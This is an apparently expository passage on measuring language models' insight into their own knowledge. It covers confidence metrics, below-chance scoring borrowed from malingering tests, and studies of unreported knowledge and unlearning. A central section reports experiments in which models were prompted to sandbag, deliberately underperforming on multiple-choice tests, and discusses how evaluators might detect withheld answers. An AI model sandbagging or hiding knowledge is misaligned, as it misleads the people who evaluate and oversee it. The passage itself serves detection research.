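As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the patch more than half the time. At the contrast where they judged the tilt correctly on 75% of trials, they bet on the patch on about 69%. Peters and Lau showed that an ideal observer has a similar gap, so it need not mean that people have knowledge without awareness. Noise from only one interval affects the tilt judgment, but noise from both affects the bet, so the blank interval will sometimes seem more convincing by chance.

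People bet on the patch about half the time when they had its tilt wrong, and more often when they had it right. They were therefore judging whether their answer was correct, not just noticing which interval contained the patch.

Peters and Lau then added noise to the ideal observer's bets to imitate people who lacked awareness. The original model explained 56.5% of the variation in people's behaviour, and the noisier versions explained 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9%. The trend is evidence against a large loss of insight, but the smallest amount of noise made so little difference that a slight loss remains possible.

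In an informal survey for the same study, 94% of respondents said they believed in subliminal perception, but 64% said nobody had convincingly demonstrated that people can discriminate stimuli they are unaware of. Peters and Lau concluded that anyone who can discriminate a stimulus probably has some conscious experience of it. People may call a stimulus unseen only because it is faint compared with the others in the experiment. That would explain the gap between Cheesman and Merikle's subjective and objective thresholds without assuming unconscious perception.

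The result doesn't rule out every kind of unconscious perception. A stimulus might, for example, speed up a later response even if no one can identify it. The experiment also tested only people with normal vision, and any useful hunch counted as awareness. A control study partly addresses the concern about hunches. When asked which interval looked more *visible*, people could pick the one with the patch as soon as they could judge its tilt.

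The method also suits language models. A tester can pair each botanist the model says it doesn't know about with an invented one, ask for both birthplaces with four options each, and then ask which of its two answers the model would rather bet on. If the model has above-chance accuracy on the real botanists and some insight into that accuracy, it should bet on those answers more than half the time. It might also do so because it recognises the real names, so the tester should check, as Peters and Lau did, that it bets on the real botanist's birthplace more often when its answer is right.

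### Blind insight

Confidence can also track accuracy when the answers are no better than chance. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported this after combining eight experiments with 450 students. The students memorised strings of letters, then learned that a complex set of rules had determined the letters' order. They judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings obeyed the rules, and rated their confidence from 50 (a coin toss) to 100 (certain).

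Scott and colleagues wanted to study people who had learned nothing useful about the rules, but choosing those with low scores risked regression to the mean. They therefore chose people by their early answers and analysed only the later ones. Students chosen by the first half of the test still beat chance in the second half (d′ = 0.20). Choosing by the first three quarters instead left 33 students, whose d′ in the final quarter was −0.06. The Bayes factor favoured chance performance by about 5 to 1.

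These students were right on 42% of the answers in which they had no confidence and 50% of the others. Their confidence was therefore related to their accuracy, even though their confident answers were no better than chance. The difference arose because the answers in which they had no confidence were worse than chance.

A model with a single signal can't easily explain this. If the evidence doesn't distinguish strings that obey the rules from strings that break them, its strength can't show which judgements are right. Scott and colleagues suggest that some process detected errors using information not used in the original judgement. They simulated two other explanations. Unequal spreads of evidence produced such a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy in about 1% of simulations, and an unsteady criterion produced such a low d′ in 0.2%.

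The evidence is limited. Each of the 33 students contributed only 15 or 16 answers to the main analysis, and the difference of about nine percentage points had a p value of 0.03. The researchers also chose the three-quarters cutoff after trying another, although they based the choice on accuracy, not the confidence results. Until others repeat the finding, it is mainly a reason to examine confidence ratings even when a forced-choice score is at chance.

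### Type-2 ROC curves and meta-d′

*Type-1* performance is accuracy on the task itself, and *type-2* performance is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A *type-2 ROC curve* measures type-2 performance as an ordinary ROC curve measures detection. It plots the type-2 hit rate, which is the share of right answers that got a high confidence rating, against the type-2 false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers that did.

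If "some idea" counts as high confidence, model A has a type-2 hit rate of 61% (39 of 64) and a false-alarm rate of 22% (21 of 96). For model C, the rates are 48% and 30%. For model B, both are 38%, which puts it on the diagonal, where confidence carries no information. A scale with more levels gives more points on the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

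The type-2 area depends on type-1 performance as well as insight. In a two-option task, an unbiased observer who uses the evidence optimally has an area of about 0.66 if d′ is 1 and 0.80 if d′ is 2. One observer can therefore have a larger area than another just because its evidence is better.

*Meta-d′* corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings the tester recorded. For example, if an ideal observer with d′ = 1 gives a high rating whenever the evidence is more than one unit from the neutral point, 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones will get high ratings. If another observer has a d′ of 2 but the same two percentages, its ratings are only as informative as the first observer's, so its meta-d′ is 1.

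A program searches for the meta-d′ and rating thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable, while keeping the type-1 criterion in the same position relative to d′. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 0.5 in this example. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means that they reflect less of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gets more information after answering.

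*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes blindsight as a relatively preserved d′ with a very low meta-d′. Even when GY was confident, his ratings barely predicted whether he was right. The researchers imitated this by reducing first-layer activity in a trained neural network to 1% of its normal strength. The network could still tell stimuli apart, but its confidence no longer predicted its accuracy. A weak signal in a system that learned from strong ones can therefore produce a low M-ratio, so a low M-ratio doesn't show that there is a separate unconscious route. This explanation is close to Ko and Lau's idea of a leftover criterion.

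### Dividing by a d′ near zero

The M-ratio is unreliable when d′ is small, because a small error in d′ can then change the ratio greatly. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 2 and answers 100 questions of each type in a two-option task. The measured d′ will usually be between 1.6 and 2.4, so if meta-d′ is exactly 2, the M-ratio will usually be between about 0.8 and 1.3. If the true d′ is only 0.2, the measured value will usually be between about −0.15 and 0.55. With meta-d′ at exactly 0.2, the ratio could then be 0.4, or an arbitrarily large positive or negative number. In practice, meta-d′ is also uncertain, which makes the ratio even less reliable.

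In an extreme example, Scott and colleagues' 33 students had an average d′ of −0.06 and an average meta-d′ of 1.10. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives −18, which has no sensible meaning as an efficiency. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ gives a difference, called the *M-diff*, of 1.16. This has the right sign, but it is still imprecise because meta-d′ has a standard error of 0.43.

A model's d′ is likely to be low on questions it has declined to answer. A score of 40% on four options corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, and if the model's disclaimers are accurate, d′ is zero. The M-ratio is therefore least reliable on the declined questions, which matter most here.

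### Language models on two-option tasks

The M-ratio works better on tasks that a model does well. In the preprint *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two options each. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model saw 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 sentences in each of the others.

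| Task | GPT-5: d′, M-ratio | DeepSeek: d′, M-ratio | Mistral: d′, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24, 0.86 | 3.24, 0.69 | 3.27, 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 0.87 | 2.52, 0.65 | 2.30, 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.69 |

All the M-ratios were significantly below 1, so the ratings always lost some of the evidence behind the answers. Correcting for d′ can change which model's ratings look better. DeepSeek's ratings on the positive-or-negative task had a larger type-2 area than Mistral's on speech or writing (0.80 compared with 0.67). But DeepSeek also had a higher d′, and its M-ratio was lower (0.69 compared with 0.77), so its ratings used a smaller share of the evidence it had.

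Estimating the M-ratio precisely also takes a lot of data. Even with 10,000 sentences and a d′ above 1, Mistral's ratio on the missing "the" had a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81. With 200 sentences, the interval would be about seven times as wide and would cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.5.

### Open questions and the same table twice

Researchers have also tried to apply meta-d′ to tasks that have no two-option decision. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B and the three small models from the temperature study. Each model answered the 8,000 open questions at all seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the model's confidence. An earlier version of this preprint reported M-ratios, but the July 2026 version does not.

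An open question doesn't present one of two kinds of stimulus, so it has no ordinary d′. A researcher can treat "right" and "wrong" answers as the two kinds, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio, the M-ratio, is then close to 1 by construction, however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. In Cacioli's data, differences in the M-ratio mostly reflected the slope of the ROC curve, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

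This objection also applies to Dai and Wang, who reported higher M-ratios on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. The ratio rose for all seven models, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4 Maverick. But they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cutoff, using a different cutoff for each. Their M-ratio therefore compares the ratings with themselves. The results show that the scale affects how models distribute their ratings, but they are weak evidence that a shorter scale improves insight. This problem doesn't affect the clustering on round numbers, which doesn't depend on the ratio.

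Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure of how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

information share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H is the uncertainty about correctness, in bits, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces it. The share is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. In the botanist example, the share is about 12% for model A, 2.5% for model C and zero for model B. This measure doesn't require a two-option task or normal distributions. However, it doesn't compare the ratings with the evidence behind the answers, so it can't show how much of that evidence the ratings leave out.

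On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share ranged from 15% for Gemma to 30% for the base version of Llama 3, and on a second set, Natural Questions, from 8.5% for Mistral to 16% for the instruction-trained Llama. The paper's text ranks Gemma last on both sets, but its results table shows Mistral last on the second. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the TriviaQA answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma.

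Errors in marking the answers can distort all these measures. Cacioli's original scoring program missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. Mistral's confidence had ranked as the most informative of the four models', but it dropped to third after he corrected the program. An earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence also disappeared on Natural Questions and weakened on TriviaQA. People still judged 18% of the answers the corrected program rejected to be right. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem.

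### Rating the answers to declined questions

Meta-d′ needs a two-option decision, so a tester can apply it to declined questions by offering two options, such as the botanist's real birthplace and one other town. Having both options present on every trial may also make the assumption of equal spreads more reasonable. That assumption would not have been safe for Cacioli's open questions, where the ratio of the spreads for wrong and right answers varied from 0.78 to 1.18 on TriviaQA.

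It also matters whether the confidence measure comes from letter probabilities or from ratings the model states. Letter probabilities also determine which option the model chooses, so they usually reflect much of the same evidence as the choice. To test whether the model's reports reflect its knowledge, the tester needs stated ratings. If a model's letter probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones but its stated ratings don't, the model has information that it isn't reporting. GPT-4o showed a milder version of this in Kumaran and colleagues' study, where its stated confidence predicted accuracy much less well than its answer probability did.

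Meta-d′ also assumes that the answer and the rating draw on the same evidence. A model that rereads its answer and reasons before rating it may gain new information. Servajean and Servajean point out that asking for the rating in a second message might change the results. They also cite studies questioning whether the M-ratio is fully independent of d′ and of a general tendency to give high ratings. Such differences in method may partly explain why researchers disagree about models' insight. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a preprint survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites some studies that found signs of self-monitoring in language models and others that concluded the models' confidence judgements are still far from effective.

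For a small set of declined questions, the type-2 area is safer than the M-ratio because it involves no division by d′. The tester can compare it with an ideal observer's area at the same d′, which is only about 0.58 when d′ is 0.5. At that d′, even if the model used its evidence perfectly and rated its confidence on a fine scale, the tester would need about 320 two-option questions for an 80% chance of detecting any relationship between confidence and accuracy. At a d′ of 0.2, the tester would need about 1,900. A model that seems to meet the zero-correlation criterion on 160 declined questions may therefore have had as much insight as its evidence allowed.

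## Scores below chance as a sign of withheld answers

Confidence ratings are of little use if the observer is hiding what it knows, because it can misreport its confidence as easily as its answer. The forced-choice score may still reveal the knowledge, because scoring below chance requires some information about which options are right or wrong.

Clinical neuropsychologists use this fact to assess people who may be *malingering*, or faking an impairment. In *symptom validity testing*, the examiner asks questions that a person with the claimed impairment could only answer by guessing. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set in all of more than ten trials. A guesser would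 be wrong ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

### How low is low enough

On a longer test, a score can be significantly below chance without being zero. A guesser gets an average of 25 right on 50 two-option questions. By the binomial test, the probability of getting 18 or fewer right is about 3%, and 19 or fewer about 6%, so 18 is the highest score significantly below chance at the one-sided 5% level.

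Adding answer options makes it harder to detect scores below chance, although it helps when testing for scores above chance. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, worked out the range of scores that guessing could produce in hearing tests. With 20 trials and eight or more options, even a score of zero is consistent with guessing.

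For example, an observer might avoid every answer it knows and guess blindly on the other questions. On 50 two-option questions, a score of 18 or lower is significantly low, and the observer must know nearly 40% of the answers to have an 80% chance of scoring in that range. With ten options, only a score of 0 or 1 is significantly low, and the observer must know more than 80% of the answers to have the same chance of scoring that low.

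The number of options also affects what a low score means. With two options, an observer that recognises the wrong one also knows the right one. With ten options, an observer that recognises one wrong option per question and always picks it will score zero without knowing any of the right answers.

A score below chance does not show that someone intends to hide anything. GY, a patient with blindsight, was right only 38% of the time when asked to name the location where a patch was *not*, although he was apparently trying to follow the instruction.

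### Why the test misses most feigning

People can feign impairment without scoring below chance, because they only need to do worse than they are able to. In laboratory studies, below-chance scores identify 40% to 60% of people who are feigning and correctly clear about 95% of those who are not, according to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. The feigners in these studies are volunteers following instructions, so the rates may differ among people with money or a prison sentence at stake.

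*Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) reports results from 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment for problems such as brain injury and chronic pain. Below-chance scores were less common on the Test of Memory Malingering than on two other tests. On those other two, they were more common in sections that seemed harder. Giving several tests was also more likely to produce a below-chance score than giving one.

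The Test of Memory Malingering also treats some scores above chance as suspicious. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains that a person studies 50 drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. A guesser would get about 25 right, but examiners become suspicious at 45 or fewer. The cut-off can be this high because the task looks harder than it is, and people with real impairments usually do well. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, a small simulation study, the usual cut-off identified 16 of 20 people who had been told to feign and nobody who hadn't. A second memory test identified 14 of the 20, and the two tests together identified 18.

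Setting a high cut-off requires knowing how well someone with the real impairment would score. Testers seldom know this for a language model, but they can include questions that much weaker models answer easily. If a stronger model failed many of these, testers would have reason to suspect it of withholding answers, even if it scored above chance.

Clinicians may also accept weaker evidence that a score is below chance. In *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, Binder and Chafetz (2017) argue for raising the significance level from 5% to 20% when testing people who claim social security benefits. On 50 two-option questions, this would count 21 or fewer right as below chance, which a guesser scores 16% of the time. If genuine patients nearly always score well above chance, few of them will be wrongly accused of withholding answers. But a language model that doesn't know the answers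 will score around chance, so the looser rule would wrongly flag about one in six such models.

### Telling small models to underperform

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), a preregistered pilot study, examined whether sandbagging would push language models' scores below chance. It tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each model answered 500 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under each of four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials.

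The first kind of instruction asked only for an answer. The second told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. The third used a different prompt for each third of the questions, asking the model to answer as a struggling student, to disagree with the consensus, or to pick the option least likely to be correct. The fourth warned that the test was high-stakes but didn't ask the model to perform poorly.

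Cacioli tested 12 combinations of model and subject, and planned to continue with the method if the instruction to underperform made at least three of them score significantly below the 10% expected by chance. After a correction for running 12 tests, a score was significantly below chance if roughly 30 or fewer of the 500 answers were correct. None of the combinations scored that low, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

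Qwen and Phi mostly failed to follow the instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it to some extent. In psychology, for example, its accuracy fell from 58% to 42%.

The instruction to pick the least likely answer had a much stronger effect on Qwen and Phi. Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and 3.0% in physics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in psychology and economics. Each score comes from about 167 questions, so 2.4% is 4 right answers, while guessing would give about 17. Cacioli writes that the two models' low scores would remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but with so few questions, only these four do. Llama stayed above 10% in every subject.

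Cacioli concludes that Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers but did not interpret "underperform" as an instruction to do so. Their low scores show that language models can score below chance, but the two models didn't need to know the right answers to score that low. Under ordinary instructions, Qwen got 34% of the physics questions right, which suggests that it knew about 26% of the answers after correction for guessing. If it had avoided only those answers and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 7% instead of the 3% it got. It could probably also recognise wrong options on questions where it didn't know the right one.

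### A preference for the middle of the list

When told to underperform, Llama chose option E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, although it had spread its choices fairly evenly under ordinary instructions. The same instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was the right answer. But the options were always in the same order, so Llama might have chosen the ones at E and F for some reason other than their position.

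To check this, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same three models the same 2,000 questions with the answer options in two orders. One was the original order, and the other rotated all ten options by a random number of places, with those at the end returning to the start. Most options therefore kept the same neighbours. Each model answered in both orders under ordinary instructions and under instructions to underperform, again for a total of 24,000 trials. Only Llama complied enough with the instructions to underperform for its results to be informative.

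Llama chose E for 51.2% of its answers in the original order and 49.9% after the options were rotated, and F for about 17% in both. Its preference was therefore for a position or a letter rather than for the content of an option, but this design can't separate position from letter.

Cacioli measured how evenly a model spread its choices with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. The instruction to underperform reduced Llama's value from 0.97 to 0.68, while the other two models stayed above 0.97.

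However, the main preregistered test was inconclusive. The test required Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, and Llama did so on 37.3%. Cacioli now considers this threshold too strict. Even a model that picked letters at random, with Llama's preference for certain letters, would choose the same letter both times on only about 31% of questions. Such a model would choose the same option in its new place on about 8%, but Llama did so on 19.7%, so the content of the options still influenced its choices.

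The accuracy figures support this. After the rotation, Llama got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If it had ignored the content of the options, its accuracy at E would have been about 50%, the rate at which it chose E. Llama therefore still favoured right answers, whereas a below-chance test is meant to detect a system that avoids them. In the original order, it got 21.7% right overall when told to underperform, compared with 38.0% under ordinary instructions. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Llama, though that score was still well above the 10% chance level.

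These results may not apply to other models. Both papers are preprints by the same author, and the positional pattern comes mainly from Llama, a small model released in 2024, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Even with the same questions and the randomness turned off, Llama chose E for 32% of its answers in the pilot and 51% in the follow-up, so some other detail of the setup must have changed the size of the effect. When told to underperform, Phi preferred J in the pilot but not in the follow-up.

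Cacioli suggests that larger models, which follow instructions better, might avoid right answers based on their content. They could then score below chance without favouring any answer position. Both studies also used an explicit request to underperform, so they don't show what a model would do if it withheld answers for another reason.

Nobody yet knows how often a positional shift occurs when a model is not underperforming. Models can have stronger position preferences on harder questions, so a tester who finds a shift on declined questions should compare the model's answers to those questions with its answers to questions about invented facts. If the model favours the same positions just as strongly on both sets, ignorance would be enough to explain the shift.

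### Innocent causes of a low score

A score significantly below chance can have causes other than withholding. Steffens and colleagues mention technical faults and misunderstanding of the task, and describe a child who became so tired during a sound-location test that his score fell well below the range expected from guessing. A language model doesn't get tired, but it can misinterpret the instructions. Testers can check for this by asking easy questions in the same format.

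A preference for one position can also produce a score below chance if the right answers are mostly elsewhere. Asking every two-option question in both orders brings the score of a model that chooses only by position to 50%, while a model that avoids right answers will still score below that.

Misleading wrong answers are harder to rule out because the model's choices depend on the content. If a botanist was born in a village but became famous in Uppsala, a model that doesn't know the birthplace may choose Uppsala. The coin test could go wrong in a similar way if the more valuable set always had fewer coins, because someone who judged by number would be wrong every time. The tester can replace the tempting option with a less tempting one and ask again in a new conversation. A model that was only misled should then score at chance or above, while one that avoids right answers should still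 score below chance.

A faulty answer key can produce a score below chance by marking right answers as wrong. If a program swaps the two options but doesn't update the key, a model that knows every answer will score zero. The tester should check the key against a reliable source and see whether the model's "wrong" choices are always the same number of places from the keyed answer. The tester can also run the same questions under ordinary instructions, as Cacioli did. A faulty key affects both runs, so if a model scores well under ordinary instructions and below chance under others, the key is probably not the cause.

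The way a tester selects questions can also produce a score below chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20% on Ovcharov's filtered exam questions, which is significantly below chance, but the filtering caused the low score, so it is not a sign that the model withheld answers. A tester can check whether a low score persists by using new questions chosen without reference to the model's earlier answers.

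## Language models that perform without reporting what they know

On the strong reading of blindsight, information guides a patient's choices but never reaches the patient's report. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models by comparing what a model does with what it says about itself. But a model may describe its own choices badly for more ordinary reasons, without hiding anything. It might have a strict criterion for mentioning weak evidence, the options might reveal the answer, or the question might ask for something that the task did not require.

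### Using a pattern without naming it

People often pick up regularities in a language that they can't explain. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three classic experiments on this ability with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. In the first experiment, a model read 13 short paragraphs containing nine made-up nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber". In one version, five nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the other four each had a different ending. In the other, three nouns took "-ka" and six were exceptions. The model then supplied plurals for six new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked it how it had decided and what patterns it had noticed. They ran each version 15 times with each model.

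| Model | Nouns with "-ka" | Use of "-ka" on new nouns | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5 of 9 | 75.6% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 3 of 9 | 56.7% | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 9 | 41.7% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 9 | 5.0% | 0 of 15 |

GPT-4o never named the regular ending, but it also hardly followed the rule, so it showed little knowledge that it failed to report. In the first version, 76% of the plurals in the paragraphs ended in "-ka", so a model that copied endings as often as it saw them would have used "-ka" much more than GPT-4o did. In the second version, picking at random from the seven endings would have produced "-ka" 14% of the time, but GPT-4o used it 5% of the time.

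The o3-mini runs that did not name "-ka" are better candidates. In the first version there were five, and they must have used "-ka" for at least 27% of the nouns on average, even if the other ten runs used it every time. Random choice among the five endings would give 20%, so this minimum is weak evidence of an unreported rule. In the second version, the runs that named "-ka" tended to use it more (a correlation of 0.66).

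The second experiment produced a clearer gap. Its language had two kinds of content word, each preceded by its own marker words. After reading 24 correct sentences, a model judged 96 test sentences, half of them correct. Some of the incorrect ones put a marker before the wrong kind of word. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. For a single run, with the usual correction for a rate of zero, this gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of about 1, so GPT-4o was sensitive and cautious. Yet it could not say which markers went with which words, and it failed to repair sentences that mismatched them.

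Caution does not explain the failed repairs, because Ma and Xu asked GPT-4o directly how it would fix each sentence. But GPT-4o may have rejected the wrong pairs only because they were not among the 24 examples still in the conversation, which it could have done without knowing a general rule.

The o3-mini model, by contrast, rejected nearly every sentence, including the correct ones, and in many runs it reported finding no general rule. Yet it repaired almost all the incorrect sentences by referring to similar examples. An evaluator who saw only its yes-no answers would have thought it had learned nothing. Its report that it had no rule may still have been true, since it could use the examples without one.

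How much a model reports also depends on the question. An open question such as "How did you decide?" doesn't specify what the answer should cover. In their third experiment, which used sequences of letters, Ma and Xu asked seven specific questions, such as which letters were likely to come first. Both models were more accurate on the simpler of two grammars, both when judging sequences and when answering these questions. However, the answers are hard to interpret as self-reports, because a model could reread the examples and work out the pattern only after being asked.

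### Choices that improve before the reports do

A model cannot reread examples that it saw only in training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had five preferences about one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about the noise, price and other attributes of washing machines. Each preference was a random weight between −100 and 100, so the model could not infer it from common sense. During training, the model saw pairs of products and the right choice for the character, but never the weights.

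The researchers then tested choices and reports in separate conversations. In one, the model chose between two products. In the other, it stated how heavily it had weighted each attribute. To find the weights behind its choices, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each attribute affects the probability of choosing a product. They calculated two correlations:

- *Decision performance* compares the weights behind the model's choices with the character's true weights.
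- *Faithfulness* compares the weights behind its choices with the weights it states.

At checkpoint 1000, a copy of the model saved partway through training, decision performance was 0.82 but faithfulness was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance rose to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to state its weights.

A strict criterion cannot explain the early gap, because the model had to give a number for every attribute. Clues in the options are also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers generated both the products' attributes and the characters' weights at random. The report question is a more serious concern, because choosing a washing machine requires only a comparison, while reporting requires the model to turn its preferences into five numbers. This resembles the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it.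 But the later checkpoint answered the same question well, so the model was capable of answering in that format.

The later checkpoint also made better choices, so its reports might have improved because it had learned the preferences more thoroughly. To control for this, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models by training the early and late checkpoints on the same new character. They kept only pairs in which both models scored at least 0.9 on decision performance, while the early one scored below 0.3 on faithfulness and the late one above 0.9. The pairs show that models can choose similarly well but differ greatly in how accurately they report their preferences. They don't show how often this happens, because the selection guaranteed the difference in faithfulness.

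The researchers also measured which parts of the added training affected the choices and which affected the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 means identical. The effect on reports peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. The effect on choices also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

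Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language processes to use it. They tested this by training only some layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training just the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced much more faithful reports than training all of them, while training only later layers did not. This is some of the best evidence that a model can make choices using information it cannot report, because it identifies a possible reason for the difference.

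However, when the 32-billion-parameter model could reason before answering, its faithfulness did not collapse early in training. This result comes from one run, but it suggests the model could sometimes work out what it could not state immediately, perhaps by imagining a few choices. Google's Gemma 4 models did not show the delay either. In some of their runs, decision performance and faithfulness rose together, and in others faithfulness stayed low.

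Two smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, made good choices but had negative faithfulness, meaning that the weights they stated tended to be the opposite of those behind their choices. A negative correlation, like a score below chance, means that the reports contained some information. The researchers do not know why it came out reversed.

These models stated wrong weights, and none said "I don't know". The study therefore shows that models' choices can reflect knowledge missing from their reports, but it doesn't test claims of ignorance.

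### Asking whether something changed inside the model

Ferrara's single-author preprint *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did record disclaimers. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they processed questions from standard tests. He then asked each model whether its computation had changed. In sham trials, he asked the same question without altering anything. As further controls, he used random alterations to check whether a model was noticing general disruption, and he gave an unaltered copy of the model only the visible text to check whether the text revealed the change.

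The models' yes-no answers barely distinguished altered trials from sham ones. In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials from two models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same models' activations could tell the trials apart with 95.8% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 75.0% for a Mistral model of similar size, compared with 50% by chance. Ferrara also trained a copy of the Qwen model on 800 examples to report one type of alteration. It then answered all 200 test trials correctly, which shows that a model can learn to answer the question.

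However, both models gave nearly the same answer every time. In a smaller test, Qwen always said nothing had changed. Mistral said something had changed on 95% of the altered trials and 89% of the sham trials for which it gave a usable answer. The equivalence test therefore puts a limit on how much the yes-no answers convey, but not on how much the models could detect.

Qwen's confidence ratings suggest that it had some evidence of the change. Its confidence that nothing had changed averaged 0.62 when something had, compared with 0.86 on sham trials. The area under the ROC curve for these ratings was 0.647, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. A strict criterion for reporting a change would explain why this weak evidence affected Qwen's confidence but not its answer. Alternatively, the alteration may have made Qwen less confident about everything. Qwen's result was also the largest of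 eight, and Ferrara did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Ferrara also asked three models which layer he had altered. On 967 of 1,184 trials (82%), they replied that they could not name one. Another 129 replies were unusable, and only 88 contained a guess. Ferrara counts this as refusal rather than chance-level performance, which is correct because the models did not have to answer. A second pass could require the models to choose from four layers, including the altered one. If the 967 trials were independent, about 265 right answers would beat chance at the one-sided 5% level.

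Even a forced answer might not help much, because a model can be affected by a change at layer 16 without having information about how its layers are numbered. A more suitable question might ask the model to choose between two kinds of change that affect it differently. The comparison with blindsight is also looser here because DB made successful choices himself, whereas in this study a separate classifier found the information and no task required the models to use it.

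### Removing a fact or obscuring it

Developers sometimes train a model to forget certain facts, for example to protect someone's privacy, which is called *unlearning*. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing a fact from obscuring it. If training has removed the fact, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model that never learned it. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Obscuring a fact adds competing false associations but leaves the true one in place, so the model may still choose the right answer when it sees the options.

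Sun and colleagues use three kinds of question to test whether a model has lost a fact or the fact is only obscured. For example, they ask where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, whether he was born in Rantzau (he was), and which of several listed towns was his birthplace. A model that has lost the fact should answer "I don't know" to the open question, show uncertainty on the yes-no question, and give each listed town nearly the same probability. A model in which the fact is obscured may name a wrong town in answer to the open question but still pick Rantzau from the list.

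They used these questions to compare two ways of making Llama-3.1-8B forget ten people. One method obscures facts by training the model on false passages about each person. The other, which they propose, trains it to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person. They told the second model that it must answer the yes-no questions.

| | Original model | Obscured | Trained towards equal choice |
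|---|---|---|---|
| Declined open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Right with five options | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| "Yes" to true answers | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| "Yes" to false answers | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |

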